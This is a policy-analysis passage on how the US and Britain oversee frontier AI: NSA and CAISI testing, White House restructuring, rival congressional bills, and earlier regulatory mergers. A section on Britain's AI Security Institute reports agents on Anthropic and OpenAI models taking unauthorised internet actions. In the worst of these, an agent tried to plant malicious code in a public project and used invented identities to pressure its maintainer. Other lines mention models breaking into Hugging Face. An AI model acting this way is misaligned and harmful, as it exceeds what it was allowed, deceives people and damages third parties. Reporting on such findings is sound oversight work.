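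In September Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said the company had submitted its Astra model for review and called the process "productive". CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or say who took part.

### Spies or civilians

One argument for giving this work to a security agency is that judging whether a model can break into a power company's network requires people who know how such break-ins are done and which defences hold, and much of that knowledge is secret. Publishing the tests would tell a foreign government which attacks American agencies can detect, a concern accepted even by Merve Hickok, the president of the Center for AI and Digital Policy and a severe critic of the order. Publication would also let a developer train its model to score as low as it liked. Jim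 Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, said it would be "insane" for the intelligence agencies not to have early access to models that could be used for hacking, though he also wanted a role for Commerce, according to Defense One's *‘It would be insane’ for spy agencies to lack early access* (2026). Cairncross argued that a conventional regulatory regime would be obsolete within 48 hours of completing its procedures.

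Most of the critics accept that the NSA should test models but object to its control over the result. Hickok (2026), in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*, compares the order with drug approval and vehicle safety, where agencies publish at least some criteria and keep records that a court can review. The order requires no unclassified summary for Congress and gives no role to the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. A company that believes the NSA has misjudged its model would have trouble contesting a test it cannot see. Hickok also doubts that foreign governments will trust an American spy agency to certify the AI they buy.

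The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) focuses on a narrower flaw. The NSA both helps set the standard and decides whether a model meets it, so nobody outside can catch an error. The paper proposes that federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which already have secure facilities and take no money from AI developers, should do the assessments while the agencies keep the final decision. NIST would publish the criteria for becoming a trusted partner. This looks like the most practical of the proposals because it keeps the benchmarks secret. Its main drawback is the time an extra assessor would take within a 30-day window.

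Representative Lori Trahan, whose FRONTIER Act would put oversight in a civilian agency, said the work should not be "buried inside the national security apparatus" (Nolan, 2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*). Americans for Responsible Innovation said a rulebook does not work if only the companies know what it contains. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, also objected to the secrecy. He called the framework a "de facto licensing regime" made behind closed doors and feared it would prove more arbitrary and burdensome than Biden's approach.

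Some of the praise for CAISI as the open alternative is exaggerated. Its agreements with developers included no commitments to the public, and the reports that Budd praised covered DeepSeek's models, which anybody could download and test. Secrecy is also a weak argument for the NSA, because CAISI's agreements already allowed classified testing with evaluators from other agencies. The best argument for the NSA is its skill at hacking, but that applies to only one of the dangers and doesn't justify letting the agency also decide what the public learns about a model's help with biology. Budd, a Republican, and Himes, a Democrat, both preferred that the two bodies share the work.

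### Closer to the White House

In October the administration began to move control of CAISI out of the Commerce Department. Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, led by Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to coordinate the government's AI policy. The other leaders he named were FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael and federal personnel director Scott Kupor. None of the four comes from the Commerce Department. The force is to consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and AI companies, according to Fortune's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026).

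The force has no power to regulate. Cybernews' *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI* reports that it answers to the president and Wiles and has 120 days to write a report on AI's risks and opportunities and what the federal government should do about them. That would make the report due around the beginning of February 2027. Under its charter, the force must also review how companies report breaches and other incidents, and recommend improvements that need no new law. Ferguson's membership gives the FTC, which was then investigating OpenAI and Anthropic, a seat on a body meant to keep American AI in the lead.

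Eight days after the announcement, Reuters relayed a report by the technology news site The Information that the White House planned to bring in three senior CAISI officials (CNA, *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*). They would report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser. A Commerce official said Lutnick had invited the two men six months earlier to help manage CAISI, while a White House official cited coordination problems with the department. The arrangement seems to have gone further by November, when the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reported, citing two unnamed former officials, that CAISI's officials had recently been told to report informally to a White House office. The White House did not answer specific questions about the centre.

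Critics quoted by the Associated Press feared that the White House might soften or bury findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more attention and perhaps more money. Both could be right, since an office that reports to the White House is more likely to influence a decision like the one on Mythos but less likely to disagree with the White House in public. The informality is also a problem. Congress can question a Commerce Secretary about a unit in the Commerce Department, but it is harder to establish who is responsible when staff take instructions from an office with no formal authority over them.

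Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology nonprofit, asked what role government testing plays when companies are also setting up their own evaluation teams and hiring outside firms. In September Trump had asked the leading developers for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary pact, and the administration had not said how it would check that they complied.

### Twenty million dollars or a hundred million

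The AI Security and Innovation Act, one of ten bills that the House Science Committee approved in June, passed the committee unanimously and would give CAISI the statute it lacks. The bill would write CAISI's current work into law, rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation, and order a study of whether the centre should leave NIST and whether it needs more authority. Transformer reports that some committee members had discussed moving it to the departments of Energy, State or Defense, because the Commerce Department's duty to promote economic growth can conflict with a duty to find faults in American products.

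Funding was the main point of disagreement. Figures for CAISI's budget differ because some include a loan. A bill that authorises a sum only sets a limit, and Congress must appropriate the money in a separate law.

| Funding | Amount per year | Status |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, fiscal 2026 | Up to $10 million | Appropriated |
| The same, with its share of a loan from a federal technology fund | About $15 million | In use |
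| AI Security and Innovation Act, fiscal 2027 to 2032 | $20 million | Approved by committee |
| Obernolte's amendment, the same sum as in the June draft | $100 million | Withdrawn |
| Britain's AI Security Institute | Roughly $80–90 million | In use; calculated from the ratios in the Associated Press and Transformer |

Roll Call reported that Representative Jay Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, offered the $100 million amendment and called the lower figure "insufficient", then withdrew the amendment, saying nobody yet knew how much CAISI needed. Committee chairman Brian Babin supported an increase but did not want to endanger the bill. Transformer, citing two people familiar with the discussions, reported instead that the amendments were stopped by a House rule that bars a bill from authorising more than a ceiling set by the Appropriations Committee, in this case $20 million. The two accounts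 may describe the same event, since a member can offer an amendment he knows is out of order to make a point and then withdraw it.

The bill had not become law by early December, and it will lapse when the current Congress ends in January unless it passes first. A Democratic majority would have little obvious reason to oppose a new version, because every Democrat who voted in committee supported this one.

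A statute would make it harder for a later administration to abolish CAISI, and a fixed budget would help it hire. But the Commerce Secretary would still supervise the centre and the president would still supervise the secretary, so officials could again ask a director to resign, as they did in 2026. After *Trump v. Slaughter*, Congress probably could not protect the director from dismissal if the centre gained enforcement powers. Congress could require CAISI to publish its assessments, or at least to send them to the committees, and officials could not cancel that requirement by instruction.

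### Britain leaves AI to its regulators

The British government chose the sectoral approach. Its March 2023 white paper, *A pro-innovation approach to AI regulation*, proposed no new regulator and no new law. Instead, existing bodies such as Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office would apply five principles within their own fields. The principles included safety, fairness and a way for people to contest decisions, and the regulators had no legal duty to follow them. In February 2024 the government gave the regulators £10 million to build their expertise and asked the main ones to publish their plans.

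Four of the regulators already coordinated through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, which Ofcom, the privacy regulator and the Competition and Markets Authority formed in 2020 and the Financial Conduct Authority joined in 2021. The forum does joint research, and in 2024 it opened a pilot service where a company could put one question to all four regulators. It cannot make rules or settle disputes over jurisdiction, and the regulators of medicines and workplace safety are not members. The case of Grok's sexualised images showed that having several mandates is useful but can still leave gaps between them.

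None of these regulators had a reason to ask whether a model could help build a weapon, so the British government set up a separate body. In April 2023 it announced a taskforce with £100 million; Congress later gave the American institute $10 million. At the Bletchley Park AI safety summit that November, Prime Minister Rishi Sunak turned the taskforce into the AI Safety Institute, which was renamed the AI Security Institute in 2025. The institute is part of the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology and is not a regulator.

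### What the British institute gained by not regulating

Ministers could set up Britain's AI Security Institute within months because it took no powers from Ofcom, the privacy regulator or any other body, and Parliament did not have to debate which regulator should oversee frontier AI. Companies could also cooperate more easily, because a developer takes a smaller legal risk by showing an unreleased model to a body that cannot fine it than by showing the same model to the FTC. The institute could also pay for scarce specialists, and it now has more than three times CAISI's staff.

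Transformer found that the reports OpenAI published with GPT-5.6 and Anthropic published with Mythos and Fable list several vulnerabilities discovered by the British institute and none discovered by CAISI, the US centre. CAISI may have reported flaws that the companies left out, but the contrast is still striking because both companies are American.

The British institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. Axios reported in April that the NSA's British counterparts said they had access to Mythos through the institute. In the United States, by contrast, Executive Order 14409 left the testing centre dependent on the intelligence agencies for its part in the process. The British institute still has the closeness to power that critics of CAISI's new arrangement fear, since its interim director came from GCHQ in 2025 and its chief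 technology officer, Jade Leung, also advises the prime minister on AI.

Despite that closeness, the institute published test results on 4 August, the day the White House went over its private framework. It reported that agents running on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs. It counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to plant malicious code in a public software project and used invented online identities to press the project's maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and the institute found no resulting harm.

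The disclosure embarrassed the institute as well as the companies. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off some of their safeguards, and it had not stopped them from approaching strangers. It said it was building new network controls and live monitoring. A regulator would normally have investigated a company for the same failure, but other testers could learn from the institute's account of it, and American officials had no comparable report.

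### What it cannot compel

All of this depends on developers' consent. The institute cannot demand a model, require access early enough for testing to be useful, delay a release or make a company fix the problems that testing finds. In April 2024 Politico reported that most of the leading developers had not given the institute access before release, although companies had endorsed such testing at Bletchley Park. Access improved later, as the lists of vulnerabilities in 2026 suggest, but a company can still end it if it falls out with the British government. Europe's AI Office, by comparison, can demand access to a model and fine a company that refuses.

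Parliamentary committees have asked for more than ministers have been willing to give. In August 2023 the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee urged the government to introduce a tightly focused AI bill in the next session, partly because it feared that other countries' rules would otherwise become the standard. In February 2024 the Lords Communications and Digital Committee concluded that relying on voluntary commitments from a few firms would be naïve, and asked for mandatory safety tests for the riskiest models. The Commons committee's final report, in May 2024, called the £10 million for regulators clearly insufficient and said the next government should name any developer that had refused the institute access and tell Parliament the company's reasons. Criticism of the sectoral approach continued in January 2026, when the Commons Treasury Committee accused the financial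 regulators of waiting to see what AI would do to consumers and recommended stress tests for AI-driven market shocks.

In its 2024 manifesto, the Labour Party promised "binding regulation" of the few companies developing the most powerful models. In the King's Speech that July, the new government said it would seek to establish suitable legislation. Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, said in November that the planned bill would make the voluntary testing agreements legally binding and put the institute at arm's length from ministers. He expected it in 2025. The government postponed it, reportedly in part to stay close to the Trump administration, and then considered a larger bill that would also cover copyright. It had introduced no bill by the end of 2025, and in July 2026 the institute still had no direct regulatory powers, according to Transformer. Lord Holmes, a Conservative peer,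 had offered a private member's bill for a statutory AI Authority, but such bills seldom pass without the government's support.

Kyle's plan would have removed the institute's main weakness but also weakened some of its strengths. Once the law obliges developers to hand over a model, they have a reason to involve lawyers and supply only what the statute requires. Ministers could limit the damage by leaving the institute to test and giving another body the power to punish refusals. New York and California have made a roughly similar split between the offices that receive developers' reports and the attorneys general who sue. Someone would then have to decide which body should have that power, a dispute the institute has avoided since 2023.

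## Proposals for a single US regulator, tested against earlier mergers

Britain never gave its AI Security Institute the legal powers that ministers had promised. Three US proposals from November and December 2026 would give such powers to a regulator in the Commerce Department, including the power to block a dangerous frontier model. People who want a single regulator often argue that it would also end the division of authority over AI among agencies, committees and states. Congress has consolidated authority before, in consumer finance, homeland security and atomic energy, with mixed results.

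### Three bills, one department

Representative Lori Trahan published the outline of her revised FRONTIER Act on 19 November. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced the MONITOR Act on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act, from House Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Utah Republican Celeste Maloy, is still a discussion draft. It is the only one of the three with sponsors from both parties, because Jay Obernolte, a Republican, has not joined Trahan's new version. The table follows the comparison in *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), from the newsletter Transformer.

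| | Revised FRONTIER Act | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the regulator would sit | Commerce Department | Commerce Department | Commerce Department, with new powers for CAISI |
| Who would test models | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| What a developer would need before release | No binding federal safety standards to meet | Government approval | A model that meets government safety standards |
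| What the government could block | Dangerous models | Any model without approval, and dangerous models | Models that the Commerce Secretary finds unacceptably dangerous |
| Stronger state laws | Survive | Survive | Survive |

The bills differ most in what happens when the government does nothing. Under the MONITOR Act, a regulator with too few staff would hold up safe models along with dangerous ones, because no developer could release a model without approval. Under the FRONTIER outline, the developer could apparently go ahead unless the government intervened, so the same shortage of staff might let a dangerous model through. Hashim and colleagues consider the MONITOR Act's licensing to be a formal version of what the Trump administration already does. That is their judgement of how the administration's reviews work in practice, since the executive order behind them expressly authorises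 no licensing.

Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) had criticized Trahan's first version, the July bill, for leaving too much to companies, because developers would still decide whether to release a model that posed a serious threat. But the July bill did cover the period before a product goes on sale. According to Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026), a company counts as a frontier developer once it has begun training a model with more than 10^26 operations. The bill itself, Office of Rep. Trahan's *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), defines catastrophic risk to include danger from developing or storing a model as well as from using it.

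The SAFE AI Act goes furthest on this point. Its evaluators would test a model before the developer used it internally, so they would have had a reason to examine the models that later broke into Hugging Face. The draft would also let CAISI require companies to set and keep to limits on how fast their models' capabilities grow, or on the computing power and other inputs they use. CAISI could also require a specified level of human oversight. According to Hashim and colleagues, these powers would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research.

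### What the regulator would leave to others

As Hashim and colleagues describe them, none of the three bills takes power away from the FTC. Section 5 would therefore still apply to a developer that misdescribed its safety tests, and the FTC and the new regulator could both act against the company over the same test. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable in court for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would help victims that were never the developer's customers, such as Hugging Face.

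The position of the security agencies is less clear. Under the June executive order, the head of the NSA decides which models need special attention. A statute would override the order where they conflicted, but a law that gave Commerce its own review without mentioning the NSA could leave developers facing two reviews.

States would keep the most authority. Trahan's outline replaces the July bill's limits on them with what it calls "floor preemption", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). California, New York and Illinois could keep any frontier rules that protect people better than the federal ones, so a developer might still have to report one incident to the federal government and all three states.

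The Computer & Communications Industry Association, a trade group for technology companies, wants federal law to replace state law. Its chief economist estimated in 2025 that this would save the federal government about $600 billion by 2035. Some $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue expected from faster adoption of AI, so the estimate depends heavily on that assumption. The group also counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. Most state AI laws concern uses such as hiring or deepfakes, which are not the main subject of any of the three bills. A frontier regulator would leave those laws in place even if Congress gave it full preemption.

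A regulator's start date may matter as much as its powers. Under the SAFE AI Act, the Commerce Secretary could almost immediately issue emergency orders to halt a model, but most of the other measures would begin after 18 months. If Congress passed the law in the middle of 2027, the evaluators would start work around the end of 2028. ARI said the private market for safety assessment in the July FRONTIER bill would take years to set up. The revised version and the MONITOR Act both rely on independent verifiers, so they would probably face a similar wait. In the meantime, the White House's Super Intelligence Force has told frontier developers to hire external safety auditors by 31 December 2026, though it has no power to regulate the developers.

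### Rival homes for the same job

Other members of Congress have proposed putting oversight of frontier AI in different parts of the government. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley proposed an independent licensing body in 2023, but their 2025 bill, the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, would create a testing programme inside the Department of Energy, which runs the national laboratories that design nuclear weapons. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that developers above a computing threshold would have to take part before they could put a model on the market. Senators Mark Warner, Brian Schatz and Andy Kim have proposed a safety board for AI, and Representative Ro Khanna has proposed an agency.

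A bill introduced on 10 November by Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, would have the Commerce Department write the rules and the NSA examine each covered model for up to 30 days, with a possible 30-day extension. A developer would generally have to carry out the NSA's recommendations before release, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline. MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources* reports Gottheimer's argument that outside testers lack the capacity and security clearances to replace a government review. At least for tests involving weapons, that is a serious objection to the FRONTIER and MONITOR Acts, which both depend on outside testers.

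*Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, a Reuters article relaying a Politico report, describes Anthropic's own draft. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and alert it within 72 hours if they found an imminent danger from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping control. The department could then ask a federal judge in Washington to suspend the model. No other department, agency or officer could suspend a model's development, release or internal use.

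The draft deals with overlap between federal agencies more directly than the three congressional bills seem to. Anthropic has reason to care about this, after its dispute with the Pentagon and the nearly three weeks in June when the government kept the company's most advanced models suspended. The draft would give a single department the power to stop a model, but that power would be hard to use, because the danger would have to be foreseeable and imminent and meet the casualty or damage thresholds in California's SB 53. It would also override some state laws, apparently including SB 53. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

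Two proposals would come closer to a regulator for the whole industry. One is Senator Bernie Sanders's plan for a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. His bill would require companies to suspend work on advanced AI until the department had set safety requirements, and would permanently ban superintelligence, according to TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'*. He plans to revive the bill in January.

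Representative Pramila Jayapal, a Washington Democrat, has published a framework that would require every AI company to hold a public charter, much as national banks do, and to renew it every ten years. A National AI Charter Authority would approve companies worth less than $1 billion, but larger ones would need approval from Congress, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026). Every frontier developer's right to operate would therefore depend on the committees whose rivalry has slowed AI legislation. The framework also doesn't define "AI company", so it is unclear how many businesses it would cover.

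Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee again, would have NIST write the safety standards and require independent audits before release. MeriTalk's *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI* reports that she also wants human oversight of AI decisions in employment, health care and credit. Other agencies already have authority in those fields.

Congress could create several AI regulators if it passed more than one of these proposals. Ted Lieu's Kill Switch Act would give the Department of Homeland Security emergency powers and require incidents to be reported to it within 15 days. If Congress passed that bill, Gottheimer's bill and one of the three Commerce bills without reconciling them, a developer would answer to three federal bodies for the same model.

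### The case for existing regulators

The House's bipartisan task force on AI, which Obernolte and Lieu led, made the fullest official case against a single regulator. Its December 2024 report listed support for a sectoral structure among its guiding principles, mainly because sector agencies already have the relevant expertise. An agency that approves a diagnostic tool needs to understand how patients come to harm, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has spent decades learning that. By the end of 2024, the FDA had also authorised about a thousand medical devices that use AI. Obernolte has often argued that teaching the FDA about AI is easier than teaching a new agency everything the FDA knows about patients.

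A related argument is that the danger of AI depends on its use. A program that summarises text may be harmless in a marketing department and dangerous in an emergency ward, and a general AI regulator would have to understand both settings to write a sensible rule. The task force also told lawmakers to ask first whether an AI problem is new or already covered by a law. A lender that rejects applicants because of their race breaks the same law whether or not it uses software. For new problems, the task force advised Congress to act in steps, because the technology would change while a large statute was being written.

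A central regulator could add to the overlap. Bank examiners would still review a bank's lending model after an AI agency had approved the software, so the bank would have two supervisors who might disagree.

These arguments are strong for hiring tools, loans and medical devices. They apply much less to a model that can attack a power grid, because the danger exists before anyone has chosen a use and no sectoral agency is watching for it. They also assume that the existing agencies will act, but the EEOC lost interest in AI while its statute stayed in place. Obernolte, who helped write the sectoral principle, has since written bills to establish CAISI in statute and to regulate frontier developers, so he thinks the principle leaves room for a specialised body.

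The task force wanted better evidence too and recommended a study of the federal and state rules that affect AI across sectors. In February 2026 lawmakers asked the Government Accountability Office (GAO) to review the overlaps and gaps in AI oversight. That review does not appear to have come out by early December, so the debate over the new bills has gone ahead without it.

### Seven agencies into one bureau

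The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) is the most encouraging precedent for a single regulator. Before 2010, seven federal agencies shared responsibility for protecting borrowers: the Federal Reserve, four other regulators of banks, savings institutions and credit unions, the housing department and the FTC. The bank regulators' first priority was keeping banks solvent. The Federal Reserve had been able to ban abusive mortgage terms since 1994 but issued broad rules only in 2008, after the housing market collapsed. Lenders could also choose their supervisor by changing their legal form. Countrywide, then the largest American mortgage lender, did this in 2007 and came under the Office of Thrift Supervision, which had a reputation for leniency.

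The Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 gave the new Consumer Financial Protection Bureau the power to write rules under 18 existing consumer laws and to inspect large banks and many other lenders. One agency now had the main job of protecting borrowers, and the lender's legal form mattered much less.

Dodd-Frank left much of consumer finance oversight outside the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau. Banks with $10 billion or less in assets kept their old examiners, most car dealers won an exemption after lobbying Congress, and insurance remained with the states. The FTC kept its power to sue lenders that are not banks, so both agencies could pursue the same payday lender, and in 2012 they signed an agreement to avoid duplicate investigations. Dodd-Frank also generally preserved stronger state consumer laws and let state attorneys general enforce parts of the new federal one. Trahan's proposal treats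 state law in much the same way, setting a federal minimum that states can exceed.

The bureau cost roughly $600 million a year by the early 2020s. Its concentrated power also made it a target. In 2020 the Supreme Court ruled that the president could dismiss its director at will. In February 2025 the acting director, Russell Vought, told staff to stop most of their work, and Congress then cut the maximum the bureau could draw from the Federal Reserve by nearly half. The FTC and the states could still protect borrowers because the merger had left both with authority. If the merger had been complete, one official could have suspended almost all public enforcement of consumer finance law.

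The comparison with frontier AI fails because there is little to merge. Congress built the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau by collecting powers that seven agencies already held and used badly. No federal agency holds such a power over frontier models, so a new regulator would inherit little more than CAISI's staff and its agreements with developers. Its powers would be new, and the FTC, the EEOC and the FDA would keep theirs. The three bills would fill a gap, which is a good reason to pass one of them, but they would leave the government's handling of AI almost as divided as it is now.

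### Twenty-two agencies, 88 committees

The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), which opened in 2003, was a much larger merger. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress moved all or part of 22 agencies, with around 170,000 employees, into the new department. They included the Coast Guard, the Secret Service, the Customs Service and the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA). The FBI and the CIA, whose failure to share information was one of the main problems before the attacks, remained separate.

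GAO put the creation of the department on its list of high-risk government operations in 2003, and parts of its management were still on the list more than twenty years later. FEMA had been an independent agency whose head dealt directly with the president, but in the merger it lost that position and some of its staff and functions. Its response to Hurricane Katrina in 2005 was a disaster. Critics partly blamed the merger, and in 2006 Congress passed a law restoring some of FEMA's autonomy inside the department. Nobody can separate the effect of the merger from that of poor leadership and a very large storm, but the law suggests Congress thought the reorganisation had done some harm.

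When Congress created the Department of Homeland Security, it reorganised the executive branch far more thoroughly than itself. The 9/11 Commission found in 2004 that the department's leaders answered to 88 congressional committees and subcommittees, and recommended one main committee in each chamber. The House made its homeland security committee permanent in 2005, but other committees kept much of their authority over the Coast Guard, immigration and disaster relief. The Senate gave homeland security to an existing committee and left several of the department's largest parts with others. The merged department still had to satisfy committee chairs who disagreed about its priorities.

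A frontier AI regulator would avoid the worst of these problems, because it might have a few hundred employees and would not have to combine 22 payrolls or working cultures. The lesson about committees applies more closely. Putting a regulator in the Commerce Department would not change the House rules that sent the FRONTIER Act to two committees, and AP reported in early December that lawmakers had still not decided whether to create a Senate committee on AI.

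### One committee for the atom

For three decades, Congress gave a single committee responsibility for atomic energy. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 moved nuclear research and weapons production from the army to a civilian body, the Atomic Energy Commission. It also created the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, with nine members from each chamber. Bills on atomic energy went to this committee, which could send them to both chambers, a power that joint committees almost never have. The commission had to keep the committee "fully and currently informed" without waiting to be asked.

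Under this arrangement, members of Congress and committee staff spent years on a difficult technical subject, as supporters of a new AI committee want. It also combined promotion with safety. The 1954 version of the act required the commission to encourage a private nuclear industry while protecting the public from it, and the joint committee shared both aims. Many of the committee's members were enthusiastic about nuclear power, and some represented states with large nuclear facilities.

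In 1956 the Atomic Energy Commission's expert advisers doubted that anyone knew enough to say the proposed Fermi reactor near Detroit would be safe. The commission approved its construction anyway and withheld the advisers' report from the public. Senator Clinton Anderson, who chaired the Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, objected strongly, and in 1957 Congress required such reports to be public and made hearings on reactor licences compulsory. The committee could therefore check the commission it favoured, but the reactor was still built. Part of its fuel melted in 1966, without a serious release of radiation.

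Federal control also displaced the states. Minnesota set stricter limits than the commission's on radioactive releases from a power plant, but a federal appeals court held in 1971 that only the federal government could regulate that danger. The Supreme Court affirmed the ruling the next year, leaving sole authority with the commission, which had set the looser limits.

By then critics, including scientists who had examined the commission's work on reactor cooling, were arguing that it could not police an industry it was promoting. Congress abolished the commission in 1974 and gave responsibility for safety to a separate Nuclear Regulatory Commission. In 1977 Congress also abolished the joint committee, divided its work among several standing committees, and gave states some authority over radioactive air pollution.

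The benefits and dangers of such a committee are harder to predict for frontier AI than for atomic energy. The federal government built the first reactors and bombs and classified much of the science. Until 1964 it also owned all the reactor fuel, so it could control the technology by controlling the material. Private companies build frontier models, sell them to millions of people and know more about them than any official does. A committee would have to learn much of the subject from those companies, so it could become close to the industry even faster than the atomic committee did.

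The conflict between promotion and safety is easier to compare with earlier mergers. The Commerce Department exists partly to help American companies sell their products, and since 2025 CAISI's tasks have included opposing burdensome foreign regulation of American technology. All three bills would ask the department to block dangerous American models, perhaps just as a Chinese competitor was about to release its own. Congress could instead put safety in a separate commission, as it did for nuclear power in 1974. That commission would have no duty to promote exports, but after *Trump v. Slaughter* the president could probably still influence its decisions.
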